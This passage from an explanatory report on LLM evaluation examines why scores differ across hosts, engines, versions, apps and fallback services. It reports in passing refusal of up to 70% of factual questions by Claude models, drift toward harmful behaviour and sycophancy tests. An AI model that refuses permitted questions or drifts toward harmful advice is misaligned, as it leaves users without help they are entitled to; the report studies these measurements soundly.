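| Cerebras, Deepinfra, Fireworks, Nebius, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Google Vertex | Not listed | 83.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | Not listed |

Even after the fixes, the best and worst hosts were four problems apart. Balunovic and colleagues had measured o3-mini at 86.7% on the same competition, so gpt-oss-120B could rank above or below it depending on the host.

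Azure scored low because its old version of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, ignored the effort setting and used "medium" for every request. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, which probably explains its score.

### Why the same weights score differently

Hosts can save memory by quantizing a model (storing its weights at lower precision, such as 4 bits each instead of 16). *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* cites earlier work in which 4-bit and 8-bit versions lost 2 to 8 points of accuracy.

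Hosts also choose their own settings. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, examined 37 endpoints for Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it on OpenRouter. Eight served 4-bit weights, at least six ignored the requested temperature, and two added their own system message, according to their documentation. Even a developer's own endpoint may not use neutral settings. The Qwen developer's endpoint, for example, applied a presence penalty, which discourages a model from reusing tokens.

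*The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) isolates the effect of the inference engine, the program that loads a model's weights and generates text. It compares six engines on five open-weight models of 4 to 30 billion parameters, keeping the prompts, precision and hardware constant and the temperature at zero. The largest gap was on GSM8K, where DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.5% with the reference engine and 61.9% with Ollama.

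Two hidden defaults in Ollama explain much of that gap. It added an extra start-of-text token to the prompt, and removing the token raised the score by 7.4 points. It also applied a repetition penalty, which is poorly suited to arithmetic because solutions have to repeat numbers. Turning off the penalty raised the score by 11.7 points. Other differences came from rounding and caching, which moved some GPQA-Diamond scores by up to 3.5 points (seven questions) in either direction. Excluding Ollama, the largest gap in the study is 5.3 points.

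Pape and colleagues found that five models ranked in the same order as on the reference engine in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark. But each comparison ran all five models on one engine, while models in a public ranking often run at different hosts. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B scores 84.2% and the DeepSeek model 78.5% when both use the reference engine. With Llama on Ollama and the DeepSeek model on vLLM, the order reverses, with Llama at 74.3% and the DeepSeek model at 78.3%.

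Outdated chat templates can also cause problems, particularly when a model calls tools. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* advises users of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 to download a version with an updated template.

### Failed requests

In late 2025, Epoch AI compared hosts on GPQA-Diamond, using gpt-oss-120B at three effort levels, GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B and two versions of Kimi K2. It averaged four runs for each host. It also ran GLM-4.6 on tau-bench Retail, in which one model acts as a customer-service agent and another plays the customer. GLM-4.6 played both parts through the same host, so a faulty endpoint could disrupt either side. Scores varied between hosts for every model, more for some models than for others, and many of the problems had little to do with the model weights.

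| Problem | Hosts affected |
|---|---|
| Rate limits: the host rejected requests that arrived too quickly | DeepInfra, Parasail, SiliconFlow and others, mainly with GLM-4.6 |
| Empty or cut-off replies, although the model had not reached the length limit | AtlasCloud, Mancer, Fireworks (through OpenRouter) |
| A lower output limit than the host advertised | SiliconFlow, Friendly, Cerebras |
| The effort setting did not arrive correctly from OpenRouter, so all three levels scored the same | Amazon Bedrock |
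| No reply within ten minutes | A few replies; hosts not named |

Epoch AI left out hosts whose output limits were too low for a model to finish the test. For gpt-oss-120B, these included Cerebras, one of the top hosts in the AIME test. A host that works well for one benchmark may therefore be unusable for another.

Hosts served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Bugs are common when a model comes out, and hosts fix them over time, but independent evaluators want to publish as soon as possible. An early ranking may therefore underrate a new open-weight model relative to proprietary models served by their owners.

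In this experiment, Epoch AI marked an answer wrong if the request kept failing, which it doesn't do on its own leaderboard. This rule can lower a score substantially. Four runs of GPQA-Diamond make 792 requests. If 79 of them fail and the model answers 570 of the other 713 correctly, it scores 72.0% when failures count as wrong and 79.9% when they are excluded.

As with unreadable replies, the better figure depends on what caused the failures. If rate limits caused them all, the model would probably score about 80% once every request got through. Timeouts and cut-off replies mostly affect harder questions. If the model could have answered half of the 79 failed questions correctly, its score should be about 77%. If the host's output limit is too low, retrying won't help and the evaluator needs a different host.

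Some failures can be mistaken for wrong answers. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found hosts that returned the standard success code with an empty reply or an error message. They rate both faults as very common but give no counts. They work for a company that routes requests between hosts, so they have an interest in showing that hosts differ. A harness that checks only the code would mark such replies as wrong answers. Batzner and colleagues found a similar case when they reran part of HELM. On one reasoning test, HELM's published replies from the Pythia models were empty and had scored zero, but the same models produced text and scored above zero in the rerun.

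### Developers' checks on hosts

Developers have begun to publish tests that check whether a host runs their model correctly. OpenAI's public gpt-oss code includes a test that checks, among other things, whether tool calls have the right format. Moonshot AI released a similar test for Kimi K2. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, this test sends a fixed set of conversations to a host and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own API, checking whether the model called a tool in the same cases and whether the calls were valid.

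Comparing API providers requires checking both how often the model calls tools and whether those calls are valid. In Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* results from November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking made 1,958 tool calls through Moonshot's standard API, 1,984 through its faster one, and 1,703 through Fireworks, 13% fewer than through the standard API. All the calls were valid, so checking only their format would not have revealed the difference.

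Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says that the company later added AIME 2025 to the test, because long replies reveal memory faults and damage from quantization that short ones don't. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so that they can find problems before users do, which could reduce the disadvantage of new models in early rankings. These tests measure agreement with the developer's API, so they can't detect a fault in that API.

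### Different interfaces to one model

A provider may offer several interfaces to the same model. Most providers support OpenAI's Chat Completions format, which lets an evaluator use nearly the same code for many models, but some models do worse through it. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses interface, and Anthropic supports only some of its features in the OpenAI format. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench between its own interface and Chat Completions.

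MiniMax's figure is self-reported. One plausible reason for such a large gap is that tau-bench conversations have many turns, and Chat Completions, a format designed for ordinary chat, may not pass the model's earlier reasoning back to it. If so, using Chat Completions for every model puts some of them at a disadvantage.

Providers also set different rules for how developers may define tools, which complicates comparison. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) points out that if an API rejects a request before the model generates anything, the failure is not direct evidence of the model's ability.

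A proprietary model's scores can also differ between hosts. *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation* (Blackwell, Barry and Cohn, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 questions about compass directions, running the full set 90 times through Microsoft Azure and 90 times through OpenAI. The model averaged 83.3% on Azure and 84.0% on OpenAI. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to less than one question.

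### Different replies at temperature zero

At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose the most probable token, so identical requests should get identical replies. They often don't, because computers round numbers at every step, so the result depends on the order of the calculation. With three significant figures, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 still gives 1000. But adding the two 4s first gives 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010.

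A GPU adds long lists of numbers to compute each token. The order of addition can change with the number of other requests in the same batch, and because of rounding, this can slightly change the result. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then diverge. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version could alter replies significantly, especially from reasoning models.

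The effect on scores is usually but not always small. Pape and colleagues repeated each test twelve times at temperature zero, one request at a time. With vLLM, Qwen3 Thinking 30B averaged 69.3% on GPQA-Diamond, with a spread of ±2.6 points (about five questions). On GSM8K the spread was only ±0.15 points. The reference engine gave the same GPQA-Diamond score every time.

Engineers can prevent this by keeping the order of the calculations the same for every batch size. *The Deterministic Seed Your Eval Suite Set That Your Provider Quietly Ignored* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes an experiment in which this made all 1,000 replies to a repeated request identical, but the run took 42 seconds instead of 26. Evaluators who can't control the engine can average several runs, but this doesn't remove a consistent difference between hosts.

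Routing services add further variation because they may send successive requests to different hosts. *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs* (Higton, Tucker and Barrie) shows that open weights and a temperature of zero are not enough to make results reproducible when the host can change. An evaluator who uses such a service should therefore choose one host and record its name.

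### Testing which model an endpoint serves

An outsider can test whether an endpoint serves the model it advertises by comparing its replies with those of a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a method that needs only the text of the replies. The tester sends the same prompts to both, several times each, and counts the positions at which two replies to a prompt have the same character or token. The test statistic is

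$$D=\bar{k}_{RR}+\bar{k}_{AA}-2\bar{k}_{RA}$$

Here $\bar{k}_{RR}$ is the average number of matches between two replies from the reference copy, $\bar{k}_{AA}$ is the average between two from the API, and $\bar{k}_{RA}$ is the average between one reply from each. If the reference copy and the API serve the same model in the same way, the three averages should be about equal and $D$ near zero. If the averages are 12, 14 and 9, $D$ is 12 + 14 − 18 = 8. To test whether chance could produce a value that large, the tester shuffles the replies between the two groups many times and recalculates $D$ each time.

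With 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical alteration, such as quantization or a hidden watermark, about three times in four. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 endpoints for four Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per test.

A flagged endpoint does not necessarily give worse answers. On a programming test, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the distance that $D$ estimates and the difference in accuracy ($R^2=0.39$). An endpoint can also serve the right weights with unusual settings. Outsiders don't have a proprietary model's weights, so they can only compare a reseller's replies with those from the owner's API, or the API's current replies with its earlier ones.

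Occasional substitution is harder to detect. If a host sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model that scores 20 points lower, the measured score falls by only two points. Mei and colleagues designed a test for this that allows for legitimate differences in settings. It uses a local copy of the claimed model to measure how unlikely each reply is compared with what that model normally writes. A different temperature or penalty shifts all the replies, so the test fits one temperature to the whole batch, which cancels most of the shift. It then counts the replies that are still outliers. For short Qwen replies, it flags an endpoint if more than 7 of 200 are outliers.

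At that 10% substitution rate and with 200 requests, the test always detected DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash posing as Qwen3.8-27B. It detected the previous Qwen release from one host only 33% of the time when replies were short, and almost never detected the same release from the developer's own platform when replies were longer. False alarms stayed below 7% at each of the 26 hosts with ordinary settings. Gao and colleagues' method, adjusted to tolerate the same honest variation, never detected 10% substitution in the short-reply tests. The first test's own developers made that comparison, but it suggests that passing such a test is weak evidence against occasional substitution.

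### Unofficial resellers

Substitution is a greater concern with unofficial resellers, which offer proprietary models more cheaply or in countries that the owners don't serve. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers. They fingerprinted 24 endpoints from three of these services by sending each one set questions and finding the known model whose answers were most similar. Eleven endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. At two of the services, the model advertised as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

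Some of these mismatches may be errors. In four of the 11 cases, the closest match was a larger or newer relative of the advertised model, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. A reseller trying to cut costs would have little reason to make that substitution. In a check with known models, the fingerprinting method wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. Gao and colleagues' test wrongly flagged about 5% and missed 19%. Another audit, *KBF* (2026), found that 7 of 28 reseller endpoints were inconsistent with their references. Most of the seven advertised expensive proprietary models.

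A matching fingerprint doesn't guarantee a valid score either. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of MedQA's medical questions correctly through Google's API but about 37% through each of the three resellers, although all three resellers' endpoints had the right fingerprint. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why. An evaluator who has to use a reseller would also need to run part of the benchmark through the official API.

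## Which version and which product was tested

Even on the developer's own API, the same model name can refer to different systems. Some names identify a fixed snapshot, while others switch to a newer version whenever the developer releases one. The software around the weights can also change, and the chat app that most people use may answer differently from the API.

### Names that move and models that disappear

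A model's API name doesn't always show whether the model behind it can change. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, list the names they used to test seven systems. Two names, "gpt-5.4-2026-03-05" and "claude-haiku-4-5-20251001", include a date. "gpt-5.3-chat-latest" points to the newest version, so an evaluator who repeats the test a month later may get a different model. "claude-opus-4-6" has neither a date nor the word "latest", so an evaluator would have to look up whether it can change.

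When a model name can point to different versions over time, the model behind it can change a great deal. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one such name, two months apart. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

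Snapshots avoid this problem only while they remain available. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) reports that OpenAI kept them for only a few months in 2023. Once an owner switches off a proprietary model, outsiders can no longer check its old scores or run it on a new benchmark. An open-weight model can still be tested as long as someone keeps a copy.

Retirement also affects grader models. In the first half of 2026, Artificial Analysis had to replace the graders of two of its tests because Google was withdrawing the Gemini versions that graded them. For another test, in which a second model plays the customer, it chose an open-weight Qwen model for that role, partly so that it could keep using the same version.

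A table that evaluators fill in over many months can therefore include models that were never available at the same time, with scores from different graders or different tests. Artificial Analysis has used nine versions of its index since January 2026. On 9 June, it gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9, about 3.5 points above Claude Opus 4.8. A week later, after it had replaced several tests, the scores were 60 and 56. A table that combined Fable's earlier score with Opus's later one would show a lead of nearly nine points instead of four. By the second date, Anthropic had also temporarily withdrawn Fable 5, so nobody could use the top-scoring model.

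### The dispute over GPT-4

In the summer of 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 had become worse, and some suspected OpenAI of weakening it to save money. OpenAI denied this. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) then compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and reported that GPT-4 had become much worse at recognising prime numbers and at writing code that would run. Many readers took this as proof of their suspicions, although Zaharia said that he and his coauthors were not suggesting deliberate degradation.

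Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, objected that all 500 numbers in the first version of the prime-number test were prime. A model that always answered "prime" would score 100% and one that always answered "composite" would score zero, though neither could tell primes from composites. OpenAI still offered the March and June versions of the model, so Narayanan and Kapoor tested both on 500 composite numbers. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", so they concluded that both were equally bad at the task. The March version listed the divisors to try but didn't carry out the divisions.

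Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own. They also reran the code test after removing any extra text around the code. The table gives GPT-4's scores from the revised paper, including those for a second mathematical task, counting "happy numbers". (A number is happy if replacing it with the sum of its squared digits, over and over, eventually gives 1.)

| Task and procedure | March 2023 | June 2023 |
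|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite, asked to reason step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Prime or composite, not asked to reason | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Happy numbers, asked to reason step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Happy numbers, not asked to reason | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| Code, submitted exactly as written | 52% | 10% |
| Code, after removing the text around it | 52% | 70% |

The June version's 51.1% on the first task comes almost entirely from answering "composite". It got 499 of the 500 composite numbers right but only 12 of the 500 primes. The March version's 84% is harder to dismiss, because even if it recognised every prime, it must also have got at least 340 composites right. But these composites were easier than the ones Narayanan and Kapoor used. Chen and colleagues drew them at random from the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two-thirds of which are even or end in 5. Narayanan and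 Kapoor excluded numbers with factors below 30, so the last digit did not reveal the answer. The March version may have been good at spotting easy composites but poor at spotting harder ones.

When the happy-number prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the March version wrote about 2,160 characters on average, and the June version wrote ten. When the prompt didn't ask for reasoning, the June version scored slightly higher. The June version had largely stopped following the instruction to reason, which is a change in behaviour. Showing that it could still reason as well as before would have required a prompt that made it reason.

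On the code test, the June version put formatting marks around its programs, and the website that checked them rejected anything that wasn't pure code. Narayanan and Kapoor had complained that the first version of the study penalised this without checking whether the code was correct. With the marks removed, the June version solved 35 of the 50 problems and the March version solved 26. That gap is small enough to be chance, but it certainly doesn't show a decline. A formatting problem also inflated one improvement. In a scaffold that answers questions by searching Wikipedia, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, at least partly because the scaffold could not read the March version's replies.

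Narayanan and Kapoor attributed the pattern to how developers train models. A model gets its abilities mainly from pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat often, while its behaviour depends heavily on fine-tuning, which developers redo regularly. They therefore expected abilities to stay much the same and behaviour to vary, though they accepted that this does little to help someone whose prompts have stopped working. The distinction matters for a leaderboard because, with a fixed prompt and a strict parser, a change in behaviour can look like a large loss of ability.

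### Faults under an unchanged name

In April 2024, users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied, in a comment that Willison recorded, that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and ran the same software. He said he did not see where drift could occur.

In August and September 2025, three separate faults in the software that serves Claude lowered the quality of its replies, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, another put odd characters or broken code into some replies, and the third made the system choose lower-quality responses too often.

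Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of notices posted during the incident, gives dates for two of the bugs. The first affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and got worse from 29 August. The second affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September, and Anthropic later found that it had also affected Claude Opus 3. At the peak, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

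None of this changed the models' names. If a misrouted request was 20 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer (the true figure could be quite different), a benchmark run at the peak of the misrouting would have scored Sonnet 4 about 3.2 points too low. A run in July would have been unaffected.

In its report on the faults, quoted by Willison, Anthropic denied ever lowering quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. It said that users' detailed complaints had helped it find the bugs, and admitted that it had taken too long to notice them itself. An outside evaluator who tests a model once is unlikely to recognise such a fault if the company that runs the servers missed the faults for weeks.

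### Detecting a change from outside

Chauvin and colleagues point out that users have no practical way to verify that a snapshot stays fixed. Rerunning a benchmark can miss changes because gains and losses can cancel out. Between the two 2023 snapshots, GPT-3.5's score on a US medical licensing exam fell by only 0.8 points, although 27.9% of its answers changed.

Comparing the answers themselves is more sensitive, but it requires a baseline, since even an unchanged model can give different answers from run to run. Chen and colleagues measured this baseline for GPT-3.5 on an opinion survey. Two runs of the March snapshot disagreed on 2.8% of the questions and two runs of the June snapshot on 7.0%, while 27% of the answers changed between March and June. Randomness could therefore explain only a small part of the change.

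Kaplan's method for detecting changes in how a model tends to behave includes this comparison as a formal step, called a null test. He takes two samples from the same model and checks that the measured difference is about zero. He then fine-tunes the model on data that contain a known share of harmful medical advice, to find the smallest shift the method can detect. With a modest number of questions, the method reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points.

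One of Kaplan's two models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked no different from those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training data was harmful. Its answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew when reasoning was off. A check at one reasoning setting can therefore miss a change that appears at another. Kaplan induced these changes himself in two small open-weight models, so it isn't known how well the method would detect a provider's ordinary updates.

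Other methods look for any change at all. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly ask for the same tokens and track their log probabilities, which can shift even when the reply stays the same. After allowing for random variation, they could detect a single step of fine-tuning, but the method works only on the minority of endpoints that return token probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the output. It looks for "border inputs", prompts at which a tiny change in the model greatly alters the mix of replies. One way this can happen is a near-tie between two possible next tokens. By the sampling formula given earlier, the odds between tokens with logits $z_1$ and $z_2$ at temperature $T$ are

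$$\frac{P_1}{P_2}=e^{(z_1-z_2)/T}$$

If two tokens have equal logits, the model chooses each half the time. If an update then raises the first token's logit by 0.02, the model would choose that token 50.5% of the time at a temperature of 1, too small a difference to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it would choose it 88% of the time, and a few dozen requests would reveal the change. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the alternatives, which makes it feasible to monitor many endpoints continuously.

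After an alarm from either method, the evaluator still has to rerun the benchmark to find out whether scores have changed. The cause may lie outside the weights. In 2025, for example, altered system prompts caused three incidents with xAI's Grok on X.

### The API and the chat app

Evaluators usually test models through an API, but most people use them in an app such as ChatGPT. The app adds its own system prompt and may add filters, tools or routing. Wang and colleagues at Stanford measured how much difference this makes by sending the same questions through both the API and the app. They tested seven systems: GPT 5.3 Instant, GPT 5.4 Thinking, three Claude models, and Gemini 3 Flash in its Fast and Thinking modes.

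Six of the nine benchmarks were familiar: ARC-Challenge, GSM8K, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. Running all 28,659 questions from these six through the apps would have taken too long, so the team used 858 that earlier researchers had picked as the most informative. They added 200 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and 200 from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The ninth benchmark, AITA, measures sycophancy. It presents 100 personal disputes twice, with right and wrong reversed the second time, and checks whether the model sides with the writer both times.

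Between March and May 2026, the team ran every question five times through the apps and five times through the APIs. Each attempt in an app used a new chat in a clean browser, with memory and personalisation off. They turned off web search and other tools in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini had no such setting, so they told it not to search. They sent the app and API requests within seconds of each other, so that an update was unlikely to affect only one of them. They scored both sets of replies with the same software.

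All seven systems were more accurate through the API than through the apps, by an average of 3.4 percentage points. The gap ranged from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 for GPT 5.4 Thinking. GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 differed by an average of 4.5 points on the same benchmarks when both ran through the API. Some gaps on single benchmarks were much larger, including 28.4 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 on AITA and 19.0 for GPT 5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande. The apps were also less consistent, giving the same result on a repeated question 94.8% of the time, compared with 96.9% for the API.

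On some benchmarks the app did better, and this could reverse the order of two models from one company.

| Benchmark | System | API | App |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | GPT 5.4 Thinking | 92.8% | 90.8% |
| BBQ | GPT 5.3 Instant | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| WinoGrande | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.4% | 88.3% |
| WinoGrande | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.3% | 89.0% |

To compare whole rankings, the team used Spearman's rank correlation. If $d$ is the difference between a system's two ranks and there are $n$ systems with no ties, it is

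$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

With seven systems, identical rankings give a rank correlation of 1, and swapping two neighbours lowers it to 0.96. The average over the nine benchmarks was 0.52, so the API rankings predicted the app rankings only moderately well.

Much of the disagreement came from benchmarks on which the systems were nearly tied. The correlation was 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, where scores ran from about 12% to 63%, but 0.11 on MMLU, where they ran from about 92% to 96%. The six familiar benchmarks averaged 143 questions each, and on a test of that size four points is about six questions. Two sets of API runs might not agree closely on the order of systems so near each other, so the app may not account for all of the reshuffling on MMLU.

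Wang and colleagues also tried to reproduce the apps' behaviour through the API. For five systems, they added system prompts that people had published as the apps' own. This made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the apps', but barely affected accuracy. The average absolute gap went from 6.5 points to 6.4. The published prompts may have been incomplete or out of date.

They then varied the sampling and reasoning settings, one at a time, for four models on BBQ and HellaSwag. Changing the temperature or the cut-off that excludes unlikely tokens made no significant difference in any of the eight model-benchmark combinations. Changing the reasoning effort made a significant difference only for GPT 5.4 on HellaSwag, where accuracy varied by 2.2 points. These tests left out WinoGrande and AITA, which had the largest gaps, so they don't rule out reasoning effort as a cause of those gaps.

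The team matched each app to an API name using documentation and the names shown in the apps. Companies don't generally reveal which version answers, so the team can't be sure that each pair used the same weights, and some of the gap could be a difference between models. The study covers only seven systems from three companies, with one type of subscription for each, and its short test questions may not represent longer conversations. Still, it gives good reason to doubt that a score from an API applies to the app, particularly when the claimed lead is one or two points.

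### When a second model answers

A service can also pass some requests to another model. In June 2026, Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, objected to ranking single open models alongside services that route requests between models or fall back from one to another. The reply was that such rankings compare services.

Artificial Analysis's own terms don't make clear whether it scores models or services. Its *Benchmarking Methodology* defines an endpoint as a hosted instance of a model, which doesn't quite describe an address where either of two models may respond. It also presents the Intelligence Index as a way to compare language models. For Claude Fable 5, Artificial Analysis can fairly be said to have measured a service, but a reader could easily mistake the entry for one model's score.

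A service that routes requests among several models can score higher than any of them. Suppose one model scores 90% on mathematics and 60% on law, and another scores the reverse. Each averages 75%, but a service that sends every question to the model that is better at that subject averages 90%. Ranking this service beside single open models would put those models at a disadvantage, even though anyone could build a similar service from them.

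When a safety check blocked a request to Fable 5, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered instead. Artificial Analysis recorded this fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its index. Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by about four points overall. If its lead would have been the same on the blocked tasks, the fallback lowered its index score by about 0.3 points compared with answering every task itself. But it raised the score considerably compared with refusing those tasks.

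The effect depends on the subject, with fallback occurring on 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam but only 2% of the tasks in GDPval-AA, which tests ordinary professional work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports the results when the evaluation company Vals AI scored Fable 5 both ways.

| Vals AI's results for Fable 5 | With Opus 4.8's answers | With refusals counted as failures |
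|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 93.18% (2nd place) | 55.56% (94th place) |

About two-fifths of Fable 5's credit on GPQA-Diamond therefore came from Opus 4.8. The first score is a reasonable guide for customers who turn the fallback on, and the second for those who leave it off. Neither shows how well Fable 5 itself would do on the blocked questions. To measure that, evaluators would have needed Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the extra safeguards, which Anthropic had not released to the public.

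Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, separated out the tasks that Fable 5 had finished without Opus 4.8 taking over. In Claude Code, this required searching the logs, because the replies didn't show when Opus 4.8 had taken over. On those tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8%, GPT-5.5 23.8% and Opus 4.8 15.8%. On all tasks, Fable 5 with its fallback passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%. Of these methods, comparing every model on the same unblocked tasks comes closest to comparing the models themselves, but it leaves out the subjects that the safety checks block.

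Artificial Analysis deals with this problem by labelling models that use fallback. In June it listed the model "with Opus 4.8 fallback", and it lists the later Fable 5.1 under names such as "Claude Fable 5.1 (Max, Default Fallback)". The labels show that another model may have answered, but not how often. The launch reports give figures for this, but they measure it differently. Fable 5's report gives the share of tasks that involved fallback, about 8%, while Fable 5.1's gives the share of output tokens that came from other models, about 4%. A long task can contain hundreds of times as many tokens as a short answer, so these figures don't show whether Fable 5.1 relied on other models less than Fable 5 did.

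## Refusals, filters and comparisons of safety behaviour

With the fallback turned off, Fable 5 lost so many points to blocked questions on GPQA-Diamond that it ranked 94th. On a safety test, the same blocks could have counted in its favour.

A prompt may not get a complete answer because the model declines to give one, a provider's filter blocks the request before the model answers, or another filter cuts off or deletes what the model has written.

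| What happens | What the harness may receive | On a test of ability | On a test of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model declines | Ordinary text, such as "I can't help with that" | Wrong, unless the benchmark has a category for declined questions | Safe |
| A filter blocks the request | An error, or a normal response with no answer in it | Wrong, or missing | Safe, or missing |
| A filter removes the output | Part of a reply, or nothing | Wrong, or missing | Safe, or unsafe if the harmful part got through |

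Artificial Analysis accepts that a proprietary model's score may be lower when every available API for it blocks a question, but calls the effect immaterial. That may be true of its index as a whole, though Fable 5's result shows how large the effect can be on one benchmark. An open-weight model run on the evaluator's own machine has no provider's filter, so it can't lose points this way.

Safety scores depend on how the evaluator counts requests blocked by a filter. Suppose an evaluator sends 100 harmful requests to a proprietary service. Its filter blocks 30, and the model refuses 50 and complies with 20. The service's compliance rate is 20% if blocked requests count as safe, and 29% (20 of 70) if they count as missing. An open-weight model that complied with 25 of the 100 would look less safe than the service under the first rule but safer under the second. Neither figure for the service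 measures the proprietary model alone, which might have complied with 20 to 50 of the requests without the filter.

### What a wrong answer costs

Declining can be the best response to a factual question if the model doesn't know the answer.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 20 |
| Model B | 50 | 10 | 40 | 50% | 40 |

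A leads on accuracy and B leads on right minus wrong. If each wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points, A scores $60-40\lambda$ and B scores $50-10\lambda$, so B leads once a wrong answer costs more than a third of a point. The penalty also determines when guessing pays. A guess with probability $p$ of being right gains points on average if

$$p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With no penalty, any guess is worth making. With a penalty of one point, the model needs a better than even chance.

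AA-Omniscience, the test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, came out in 2025 with an index based on right minus wrong. The company's overall Intelligence Index uses the test differently. In the version that Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in October, accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10%, and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. Leaving aside partly correct answers, the hallucination rate is

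$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{declined}}$$

Model A's rate is 100%, because it never declines, and model B's is 20%. A therefore gains 6 points on the overall index (10% of 60) and B gains 9 (10% of 50 plus 5% of 80). That three-point difference matters at the top of this table, where Claude Opus 5.5 had 58 at the announcement, GPT-6 Astra 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol 55. A model that declined every question would gain 5 points, the same as a model that answered every question and got half of them right.

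The name "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. When GPT-6.1 Sol came out in September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave it a rate of 54%. This means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 54% of the time, not that 54% of all its answers were wrong.

Some agent benchmarks also factor caution into their scores. In AutomationBench-AA, which tests office workflows, Artificial Analysis gives a task zero if the agent breaks any guardrail, a condition that was true at the start and had to stay true. An agent that completes nine of ten objectives but breaks one guardrail therefore scores lower than an agent that completes one objective and stops without breaking any.

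### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and published the results in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API and compared them with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside their models that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI left reasoning on for the Claude models in most tests and labelled the exceptions "no thinking".

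The models differed most clearly in how often they declined factual questions. One test was SimpleQA, a set of short questions written to be difficult for ChatGPT, run without web access. A grader model sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and refused. Across OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's models nearly always answered SimpleQA's questions, so they gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones than the Claude models.

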